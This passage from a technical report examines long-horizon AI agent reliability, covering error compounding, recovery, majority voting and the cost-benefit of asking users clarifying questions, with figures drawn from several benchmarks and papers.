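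The method works only if runs of the same task are independent and the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. To interpret the result as a change in risk during a task, the builder must also assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption.

When Zhao applied the method to METR's repeated runs, no reliable evidence of a falling hazard rate remained. The estimates suggested a rising rate for some of the stronger models, defined as those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. Comparing runs started at different times, Zhao found *k* above 1, with a margin that excluded 1, for all five such models in METR's older data and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer data. The result weakened when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing. It then held for three of five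 models in the older data and none of ten in the newer.

### Longer jobs can make the early steps harder

Zhao also tested the prefix assumption, using chains of small calculations in which each answer feeds into the next. Each 48-step problem began with the same 24 steps as a separate 24-step problem. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed.

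The assumption failed in all four of Zhao's experiments, including one on a second model, gpt-oss-20b. That model's accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the problem had 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest cause for both models, and explained about half of the effect on gpt-oss-20b. The experiments gave small models arithmetic exercises, and the effect may not be the same in longer office jobs. But they show that a model can fail at steps it is able to do because of what else is in the prompt.

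Splitting up the work can reduce errors. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, the error rate returned to the level of a short problem. For the report, a builder could start the calculations in a fresh prompt that contains only the figures already checked in sub-task 8. The check is essential because a wrong figure could otherwise enter the fresh prompt without the context that might reveal the error.

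The same arrangement would let the builder test whether long jobs make early sub-tasks harder, which can't be learned by recording only whether the finished report is right. The builder would record whether each run is still correct after sub-task 8 and compare the results with those from a shorter job that has the same first eight sub-tasks.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's earlier output stays in its prompt, so one error can make later ones more likely. If the assistant copies August's revenue incorrectly, the growth rate, chart and commentary will all be wrong, even if the assistant makes no further mistakes. Errors in the prompt can also make the model worse at later steps.

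Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier errors lead to later ones by giving models the knowledge and the plan they needed for a long task, then inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that accuracy on later steps fell, and also collects less direct evidence. When the same models repeated the same tasks, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual route if the previous call had done so. When GPT-4 edited code with the program SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard edits probably explain part of this drop, since they are more likely to fail both times. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing which errors to insert.

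Some studies that report a rising hazard rate may be measuring this kind of contamination. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, so most of the later steps must have followed an error. A rising hazard rate means that an agent that has made no errors so far becomes more likely to fail as it works, and the drop in accuracy doesn't show that.

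### Noticing and repairing an error

Agents usually don't catch their own mistakes. If they did, the baseline would be too pessimistic. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested six models that operate a computer through its screen, on long jobs involving several applications. Without a hint, the models noticed their own errors in only 19.8% to 37.7% of cases, and on average 9.3 to 42.1 steps late. Models that completed more jobs were not always much better at noticing errors. One pair differed by 48.8 percentage points in how often they completed jobs from a clean start, but by only 2.8 points in how often they noticed an error.

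*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which agents reported an explicit error from a tool in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. An assistant will probably react when the accounts system returns "access denied", but it is much more likely to miss a revenue figure that leaves out one region.

The researchers behind *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also traced the errors in 95 failed runs of teams of agents:

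- The error that led to the failure entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the larger of the two collections they used.
- In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in seven.
- An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. None of the responses fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it.

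A language model assigned the labels, and no human checked them. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which an agent made a mistake and fixed it. It therefore can't show the overall recovery rate.

The same paper includes a simple model of how much recovery helps. At each step, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed beyond repair. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*. A contaminated run is repaired with probability *r*ₑ (subscripted to distinguish it from the risk of misreading), fails for good with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated.

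The researchers chose *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05 for illustration. With no repair, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. With a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% are. After 20 steps, 54% are clean without repair and 84% with it. Halving the rate of new errors, with no repair, would raise the 20-step figure to only 74%. This supports Rahman and colleagues' conclusion, from their study of agent runs, that catching the first error matters more for reliability than making errors rarer. How far that conclusion holds for a particular assistant depends on its real rates, which nobody has measured for office work.

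Models seem to need specific training to recover from errors. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, further training on successful runs raised one model's success rate from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Training on examples of recovery enabled a model that completed only 24.5% of jobs from a clean start to recover from 14.9% of the failed states left by Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3, a much stronger model, recovered from fewer of them.

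An attempted repair can also do damage once the assistant has acted outside its own files. If the email goes out but the confirmation gets lost, an assistant that assumes sending failed will send the report twice. In one benchmark cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another, attaching a unique identifier to every action, so that the receiving system could discard repeats, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

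Checks within the job are least useful when the assistant has misread the goal. Sub-task 8 compares the figures with the closed accounts, so if the assistant fetched July to September, the totals will match even if the user meant other months. Restoring the agent to an earlier point doesn't help if it had already misread the goal by then. In 56 of the 95 failed runs, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In ten of the runs, a managing agent had given its team a garbled task or a different one, and the agents that did the work never saw the real question.

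### A million steps without an error

If agents can't reliably notice their own mistakes, a builder can have several of them do the same step and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so an agent that made one error in a thousand moves would have almost no chance of finishing.

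Their system, MAKER, used separate calls to a language model for each move. Each call contained the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. MAKER solved the whole puzzle without a mistake using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model.

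Suppose each answer is correct with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer. The probability that the correct answer wins by a lead of *k* votes (here *k* is a number of votes, not the Weibull shape) is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.99 and a required lead of *k* = 3 votes, voting reduces the error rate per step from one in a hundred to about one in a million. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. However, each step has to be tiny, because two calls that each make several moves rarely give the same answer, and the computation needed to reach a decision grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

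Voting also works only if the answers are not wrong for the same reason. In two test runs on 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. But a few moves in the full puzzle were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues think other jobs may need different models or reworded prompts to keep errors from coinciding.

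Few office jobs divide as neatly as this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into moves, and every move had one correct answer. Revenue queries and calculations come close to having one correct answer, so voting could work well on them. But two good summaries of the same quarter would rarely match word for word, so voting on them would require some way to judge whether they agree.

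Voting can't be relied on to fix a misread goal, because it favours whichever answer the model gives most often and adds no information about what the user meant. Suppose the manager wants the fiscal quarter, but the model reads "quarterly" as the calendar quarter three times in four. A single answer is right 25% of the time, but by the formula above, the winner of a vote that requires a lead of three is right only 3.6% of the time. If the model instead favours the fiscal reading three times in four, voting raises the chance of choosing it from 75% to 96%, which helps this manager but harms one who wanted the calendar quarter.

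Dividing the job into tiny steps can make the misreading harder to spot. Once the plan specifies July to September, a call that adds up three monthly totals doesn't include the manager's request. Every voter can then return the correct sum for the wrong quarter, and the system will accept it.

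## Deciding whether to ask or to proceed

Only the manager can say for certain which quarter the report should cover, but each question takes some of the manager's time. An assistant over-asks when the answer isn't worth the interruption, and under-asks when it goes ahead without an answer that would have been worth it. A builder can tell the two apart by estimating the value of information, the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before choosing.

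### An email assistant with three choices

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked alongside the email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something in response. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

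Suppose that opening the calendar saves 15 seconds if the user wanted it and wastes 5 seconds if not, and that a question takes 2 seconds. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the calendar, the expected savings in seconds are:

- 0 for doing nothing
- 15*p* − 2 for asking
- 15*p* − 5(1 − *p*) for opening the calendar

LookOut should ask only when *p* is between 13% and 60%. Below that range it should do nothing, and above it, it should open the calendar. If it couldn't ask, it should open the calendar whenever *p* is above 25%.

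An assistant that has received a request can't choose to do nothing, so only the upper threshold matters. At that threshold, the 15*p* appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves a comparison between 5(1 − *p*) and 2. This is the chance of being wrong times the loss, against the cost of the question. Let *r* again be the probability that the assistant has misread the request, *L* the loss if it has, and *Q* the cost of a question. If the answer settles the matter, the assistant should ask when

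*r* × *L* > *Q*

In the report job, *r* is 0.25 and *L* is 60 minutes, so proceeding loses 15 minutes on average. If a question takes 2 minutes of the manager's time, including the time to get back to other work, the assistant should ask. Asking is the better choice whenever the chance of error is above 2/60, or about 3.3%. The estimate of *r* can be rough here, because the decision would be the same if the true figure were 5%.

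The value of the answer depends on what the assistant would do without it, which may be to follow the less likely reading. Suppose a mistaken calendar report wastes only 10 minutes, because another department can use it. Its expected loss is then 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 minutes, compared with 15 for the fiscal report. If the assistant couldn't ask, it should write the calendar report, so the answer saves an expected 7.5 minutes. The answer has no value if both readings lead to the same report, as they do when the fiscal year starts on 1 January.

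### When answers are wrong, actions are final or facts are on file

Managers sometimes misread a question or pick the first option to get rid of it. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and the assistant follows whatever the manager says. Asking now takes 2 minutes and adds a 10% chance of losing 60, for an expected loss of 8 minutes. That is still less than the 15 minutes expected from proceeding without asking, but the chance of a wrong guess must now exceed 13.3%, up from 3.3%, for asking to save time. An assistant that was already 95% sure the manager meant the fiscal quarter would gain nothing from asking, even if it took no time. If the manager answered "calendar", Bayes' rule would still give the fiscal quarter a probability of 0.68, so neither answer should change the assistant's choice.

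Irreversible actions lower the threshold for asking because the loss from a mistake is larger. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the mailing list named "team" contains only the manager's six direct reports. If it is wrong, forty people receive the draft and each spends 15 minutes on it, or 600 minutes in total. The expected loss is 6 minutes, so a 2-minute question is worthwhile. In this case, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.33%. Such a small chance would be very hard to estimate for a single request, which is another reason for a fixed check before the email goes out.

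An assistant should usually look before it asks, because some facts take almost no effort to find. If it opens the last four reports and all of them cover fiscal quarters, *r* might fall from 25% to 2%. The expected loss is then 1.2 minutes, less than the 2 minutes it takes to ask. But some facts can't be looked up, such as which of two people with the same name the user had in mind. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes tests by Tencent Hunyuan and Tsinghua University in which search agents received ambiguous questions, and repeated searching often did worse than guessing. An agent may also become more confident because it has spent time searching.

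### Estimating the chance of being wrong

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to have the model state its confidence. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (June 2026) tested this on agents that shop, use websites and handle household objects in simulation. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on every benchmark and with every prompt, by averages ranging from 24 to 66 percentage points. Stated confidence can still help rank jobs by risk, but a builder would have to check it against the outcomes of past jobs before comparing it with a threshold of 3.3%.

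A builder can also run the request several times and see whether the plans disagree. If three plans out of ten cover July to September, the request probably has two readings. If all ten cover August to October, it may still have two, since a model that picks the calendar quarter one time in five would produce ten matching plans 11% of the time. It would take about 90 matching plans to show with 95% confidence that the model picks other dates less than 3.3% of the time. Even then, as with voting, agreement shows only how consistent the model is. In one variation, the model writes several clarified versions of the request and the builder compares them, which at least focuses the test on the wording.

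Matsnev objects to a single confidence score mainly because it mixes two kinds of doubt. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because the shop has hundreds of similar shirts, or because the user didn't give a size. Only the missing size is a reason to ask. Matsnev's prompt therefore makes the agent separately rate its doubt about the request, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and its confidence in the next action at each step. The agent must ask if its doubt about the request is 0.5 or more.

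Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in a shopping benchmark and a household benchmark, and ran five models on 100 tasks from each. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's questions that it asked on incomplete tasks) with recall (the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked).

| | Shopping, average F1 | Household, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
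| One score, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Doubt about the request scored separately | 0.46 | 0.68 |

Separating the two kinds of doubt clearly helped, but the results are still poor. When half of the tasks are incomplete, an agent that asks every time gets an F1 of 0.67, about the same as the best household result and far better than the best shopping one. GPT-5.1 asked on only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping tasks. The best cut-off also varied by model, so a builder who changes models would have to set it again. On the household tasks, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07.

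The extra score may also lower task success, which averaged 28.6% with one confidence score and 27.0% with the extra one. Matsnev thinks the model uses effort to judge the request that would otherwise go to the task, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

### Asking whenever more than one option survives

*KnowNo*, a method for robots, adjusts a model's unreliable probabilities so that they support a guarantee. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model then gives each option a probability.

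The adjustment, called conformal prediction, uses past cases in which the right option is known. Suppose a builder has 99 past report requests and wants the assistant to keep the right option in at least 90% of new ones. The builder notes the probability the model gave to the right option in each past request and sets the cut-off at the tenth lowest. If that is 0.2, the assistant keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. With fiscal at 0.75 and calendar at 0.25, it keeps both and asks. If calendar were at 0.15, it would keep only fiscal and proceed.

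The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, because worse probabilities lead to a lower cut-off and more questions. It does depend on three other things:

1. New requests must come from the same mix as the past ones. If a new manager arrives who prefers calendar quarters, the guarantee lapses.
2. The person must answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step.
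3. The 90% is an average over requests. The assistant could be right on 99% of the routine ones and 60% of the unusual ones and still meet it.

If a job had 20 steps, each with its own independent 95% guarantee, all 20 would go right only 36% of the time. The steps also aren't independent, since what the robot does first affects what it sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole job as one case. For each job, they record the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step, and they set the cut-off from these minimums. The guarantee then covers the whole job. But the lowest of 20 probabilities is usually lower than any particular one, so the cut-off falls and the assistant asks more often. The builder also needs records of many complete past jobs with the right choice marked at every step, and few offices keep them.

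In experiments with simulated and real robots, *KnowNo* reached the chosen success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. It suits repetitive work best, where past cases are plentiful and resemble new ones. The method doesn't account for how much a question burdens the person. The builder chooses the acceptable error rate, and the assistant asks whenever two or more options remain, whether the person is idle or in a meeting.

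### What agents do when details are missing

The *LHAW* benchmark tests whether agents ask the questions that matter when they are able to ask. Pu and colleagues made its 285 task variants from three existing benchmarks: 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many software tools; 85 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company; and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code.

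A language model first split each task's instructions into pieces. It scored each piece on how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and on how easily an agent could guess or find the right value without help. For example, an agent can't guess the name of an output file, but it can often find an input file by listing a folder. Each piece's priority for removal was its damage score multiplied by one minus its guessability score, which is a crude version of *r* × *L*. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces from each task.

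They didn't assume that a deletion mattered. They ran agents several times on each variant and sorted the variants by what happened:

- In 121 variants, the agents always failed without the missing detail ("outcome-critical").
- In 94, the results differed from run to run ("divergent").
- In 70, the agents reliably succeeded anyway ("benign").

They discarded variants that had become a different but valid task. For example, removing the age range from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves "find all users", and an agent that then finds all users has made no mistake.

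In a side test, Pu and colleagues replaced details with vague words instead of deleting them. One agent succeeded 19.2% of the time with vague words and 29.6% with deletions. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" encourages an agent to guess confidently, whereas an obvious gap may prompt it to ask. The word "quarterly" is closer to a vague phrase than to an obvious gap.

In the main test, agents could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the full instructions. The table shows results on MCP-Atlas as pass@3, the share of tasks where at least one of three attempts succeeds.

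| Model | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, could ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The size of the first drop partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had all solved, which is why those three start at 100%, and half of the variants are ones that agents had already failed. The recovery is more informative, and most of it came from the outcome-critical variants, where Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70% once it could ask. On the benign variants, GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85%, a difference of only two tasks.

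Asking helped less on the other two benchmarks. On TheAgentCompany, the average score across models fell from 66% to 30% when tasks lacked information, and recovered only to 37% when agents could ask for it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it fell from 91% to 73% and recovered to 79%, with large differences between models. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The instructions warned all of these agents that the task might be missing critical information, a hint that real assistants lack. Without it, they would probably have asked less.

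On another benchmark, Scale Labs found a much wider gap. Agents with full information had a pass@3 of 80% to 90%, while agents with partial information and a tool for asking a human reached about 30% at best.

### How much each question was worth

Pu and colleagues also divided each model's gain by the number of questions it asked. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked the user more than twice as many questions, so it gained 0.07 points per question while Sonnet gained 0.17. On SWE-Bench Pro, though, GPT-5.2's readiness to ask produced by far the largest gain. A high gain per question can mean that a model asked only when the need was obvious and missed other cases where it should have asked.

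To vary how disruptive a question would be, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 about three kinds of user. The supervisor was in the session waiting to answer, the standard user was busy with other work but available, and the executive was not to be disturbed unless proceeding would lead to a factual failure. The table shows the number of questions over 300 runs and the gain in the average share of each task's checks that the agent passed.

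| User described in the prompt | Questions | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Standard | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points |

The model adapted sensibly, asking 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical tasks for the supervisor and 0.22 on benign tasks for the executive. This shows that it can follow an instruction about when to ask, but not that it could have worked out by itself how valuable the executive's time was.

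The later questions helped less than the earlier ones. The executive's assistant asked 124 questions, which raised the completion rate by 16.7 points. The supervisor's assistant asked 142 more, which raised it by another 8.9 points, or about 27 more completed tasks over 300 runs. If a failed task wastes 60 minutes, as in the report job, the extra questions were worth asking as long as each took less than about 11 minutes of the user's time. By that measure, the executive's assistant asked too few questions, unless the executive's time was worth several times more than the time lost on failed tasks.

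Many of the questions were also flawed. A language model judged every run that contained a question, and the table shows how often it found each fault.

| Model | Badly put | Wrong target | Too many questions | Too few questions | Misread the answer | Didn't use the answer properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 39% | 15% | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 46% | 22% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
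| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 35% | 8% | 31% | 8% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 36% | 12% | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 47% | 38% | 21% | 30% | 15% |

The first column overstates the problem, because the most common fault in it was combining several questions into one, and a manager might well prefer "Which quarter, and which six people?" to two interruptions. "Wrong target" is more serious, since it covers agents that asked about something else and missed the critical detail, or asked for what they could have looked up. Among runs that failed, the average share with a wrong target rose from 41% to 58%, and the share with too few questions rose from 26% to 48%. Harder tasks may explain part of that rise. Still, a builder who only raises the number of questions can end up with an assistant that asks too many about the layout and too few about the months.

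### Giving the decision to a separate agent

Models seem to detect more gaps in requests than they act on. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise an ambiguous question when told to check for ambiguity, but usually answer it directly in ordinary use. Giving them retrieved documents made this worse. One remedy is to have a separate judge decide whether a question is ambiguous.

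Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, built a system in which one agent edits code while another reads the record of its work and looks for missing information. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs mentioned earlier, after removing details from the bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved these shares of the tasks:

| Arrangement | Solved |
|---|---|
| Details missing, no questions allowed | 54.8% |
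| One agent that checks for gaps as it works | 61.2% |
| A separate agent that checks for gaps | 69.4% |
| One agent told that details are missing and made to ask first | 70.4% |
| Full bug report | 70.8% |

With a separate checker, the system did almost as well as with the full report. So did the single agent that had to ask every time, which suggests that requiring a question is the simplest way to avoid under-asking. The separate checker has the advantage of not interrupting the user when it can avoid it. The checker asked on 68.8% of the tasks, about three questions each time, according to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a guide for users of OpenAI's Codex that summarises the revised paper.

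It also chose well when to ask. On the 31.2% of tasks where it didn't ask, it solved 76.9%, while the agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6%, so not asking made almost no difference. On the rest, these figures imply that asking raised the success rate from about 44% to 66%, or one additional bug fixed for roughly every 14 questions. If each question takes 2 minutes to answer, asking saves time when an unfixed bug would take up more than about half an hour.

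Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, also reached 69.4% with a separate checker, but it asked on 87% of the tasks and averaged 8.7 questions, nearly three times as many as Claude. A separate checker therefore doesn't prevent over-asking.

The method from *Ask or Assume?* can also ask too few questions. *CONTRA* (October 2026) compared it with other methods on a different coding benchmark, using agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and a limit of five questions, and found that it often missed necessary ones. *CONTRA*'s own method had the highest F1 with all four models. It applies the value of information directly by first looking for many possible questions, then keeping those whose answers would change how the program behaves. In the report example, the assistant might list twenty doubts and find that only the months and the recipients affect what it sends.

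### Proceeding on a stated assumption

The 60-minute loss in the report example is based on how long a person would take to write the report, but an agent may be able to redo it in a few minutes. Suppose the first line of the draft reads "Covers August to October; tell me if you wanted July to September." If the manager wanted the other quarter, saying so takes a minute and getting a new draft takes five. The loss is then 6 minutes, which raises the threshold for asking from 3.3% to 33%. At *r* = 0.25, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes, so the 2-minute question is no longer worth asking.

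Horvitz's 1999 paper "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces" gives similar advice. Two of its twelve principles are to limit the trouble that poor guesses cause and to do less, but do it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut, the paper's scheduling assistant, couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. A draft that is easy to correct draws on the manager's judgment just as a question does, and it also gives the manager something to look at.

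Some developers' instructions also tell agents to proceed without asking. The executive's prompt in *LHAW* includes the line "For minor details, make a reasonable assumption." The Codex guide recommends letting the agent run without approvals on well-specified, repetitive tasks and in automated pipelines, where nobody is available to answer. For most other work, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* recommends starting with a plan and giving the agent standing instructions to ask about unclear goals, premises and terms. Anthropic's guidance for Claude counts needless questions in simple tasks as a fault.

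These instructions leave the agent to decide which details are minor, and it may decide wrongly. The quarter, for example, is only one word in the request but determines every figure in the memo. With the executive, the agent lost about a third of what it had gained with the supervisor.

If the assistant guessed without saying so, the loss would go back to 60 minutes or more. Stating an assumption helps only if the manager reads it in time. This works for the months, which appear at the top of a draft, but an assumption about who should receive the email doesn't help if the manager first sees it in the email itself, after it has been sent.

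## Deciding when to ask and when to show the plan

The best time for an assistant to ask a question is usually after a quick look at the files and before any work that depends on the answer. If it asks which quarter the manager means after drawing three charts, it may have to redraw them all. If it asks before opening any files, it may bother the manager with something that last quarter's report would have shown.

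Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express the cost of waiting as a bound. If *V*(0) is the value of learning a missing detail at the start, then its value at time *t* is

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

Here *C*(*t*) is the commitment, the share of the job's actions that the assistant has already taken and that depend on the detail. Suppose the assistant guesses the calendar quarter and starts. By the end of sub-task 8 it has fetched and checked all the figures, so 7 of the 20 sub-tasks depend on the guess, and the manager's answer has lost at least 35% of its value. By the end of sub-task 15 the answer has lost at least 70%. If the assistant fetches four months of figures instead, *C* stays close to zero until the calculations begin.

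The paper defines *C* as a share of the actions taken so far, but a share of the whole job makes more sense. Under the paper's definition, an agent whose first action depended on the detail would gain nothing from learning it afterwards. The bound also assumes that nobody can undo a committed action. But an assistant can redraw a chart, so a late answer may be worth more than the formula allows.

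### Supplying the missing detail early or late

To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues took 84 incomplete tasks from the *LHAW* benchmark and gave agents the missing detail partway through. The detail arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model needed on average when it had full instructions. The agents had no tool for asking, so the detail came in an unprompted message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." In one further condition, agents had full instructions from the start, and in another they never received the detail.

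GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted tasks from all three benchmark sources, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas. With three attempts per condition, there were 6,048 runs. The table gives pass@3 for the two sources with the clearest results. A case is one task attempted by one model.

| Missing detail | Cases | Full instructions | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
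|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
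| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as knowing it from the start, and learning it at 70% was no better than never learning it. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Models that weren't told this produced JSON, a format for programs, and by the halfway point two of the three had to discard three to five actions.

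Input details lost their value more slowly, probably because agents can often find the data themselves. When a task mentioned "the customer database" without naming the table, agents listed the tables and eventually found the right one. The constraint results on MCP-Atlas can't show whether timing matters, because even full instructions didn't help there.

The paper's abstract makes stronger claims than its tables support. According to the abstract, goal information loses nearly all its value after 10% of the work, but at 30% it still raised pass@3 from 0.40 to 0.50, about a quarter of the gain at 10%. The paper's significance test also found a benefit at 30% on tasks that agents always failed without the detail. The abstract also claims that deferring any kind of clarification past the midpoint is worse than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, all three kinds in the table still helped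 at 90%, including constraints (0.68 against 0.56). The best support for this second claim is input on MCP-Atlas at 90%, where the shortfall is about two cases out of 28.

Late information may have helped more on SWE-Bench Pro because an agent can edit code it has already written. Another possible reason is that some of those repairs took a single action with full instructions, so for them the "10%" and "90%" messages arrived at the same moment.

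Each of these cells contains few cases. The drop in the goal row from 0.78 to 0.50 represents a change from 14 cases to 9, and several cases share a task. On the third source, TheAgentCompany, goal information made no clear difference at any point, but agents rarely succeeded there even with full instructions (0.20). The experimenters also supplied the answers, so no agent had to notice that information was missing or ask for it. Gulati and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds on the value of clarification.

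An agent also has to handle mid-task corrections well. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents on website tasks during which users interrupted to correct or revise a goal, and found that even powerful models had trouble responding effectively and efficiently.

### When models choose the moment

In another 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three of the models decide whether and when to ask. The researchers told the models in the prompt that details might be missing and that they should ask for any they needed. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its 100 sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 of its sessions, first asking 50% of the way through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

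One of GPT-5.2's questions was whether to use the first quarter of the fiscal year or the calendar year. That is the right question for the manager's report, but by 43% of the way through the job, the assistant would already have fetched and checked every figure.

The researchers conclude that no model asked at the best time. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the early window for asking about goals comes from MCP-Atlas, and these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where early goal information hadn't helped. They also say GPT-5.2 asks too much, although every task lacked some information and it asked in only about half of them. In these sessions the models, all from late 2025, tended to ask in the middle of the work, but the results don't show how much this timing hurt their performance. Sonnet asked fewer questions than GPT-5.2 and asked them later, yet it succeeded in 11%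 of its sessions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2.

### How often to check in

Once the goal is settled, the assistant can still make ordinary errors, so a long job may need reviews along the way. Let *c* be the time a review takes, *e* the chance of an error in each sub-task, *t* the length of a sub-task, and *n* the number of sub-tasks between reviews. Reviews cost *c*/*n* per sub-task. An error falls on average halfway between two reviews, so it spoils about *n*/2 sub-tasks, and errors cost *e* × *nt*/2 per sub-task. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

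*n* = √(2*c*/(*et*))

With a 2-minute review, a 1% error rate and 3-minute sub-tasks, *n* is √(4/0.03), or about 11.5. The manager should review the work every 11 or 12 sub-tasks, which is about every 35 minutes.

Supercomputer operators use the same formula to decide how often to save a long calculation in case a machine crashes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) traces the formula to a 1974 paper by Young.

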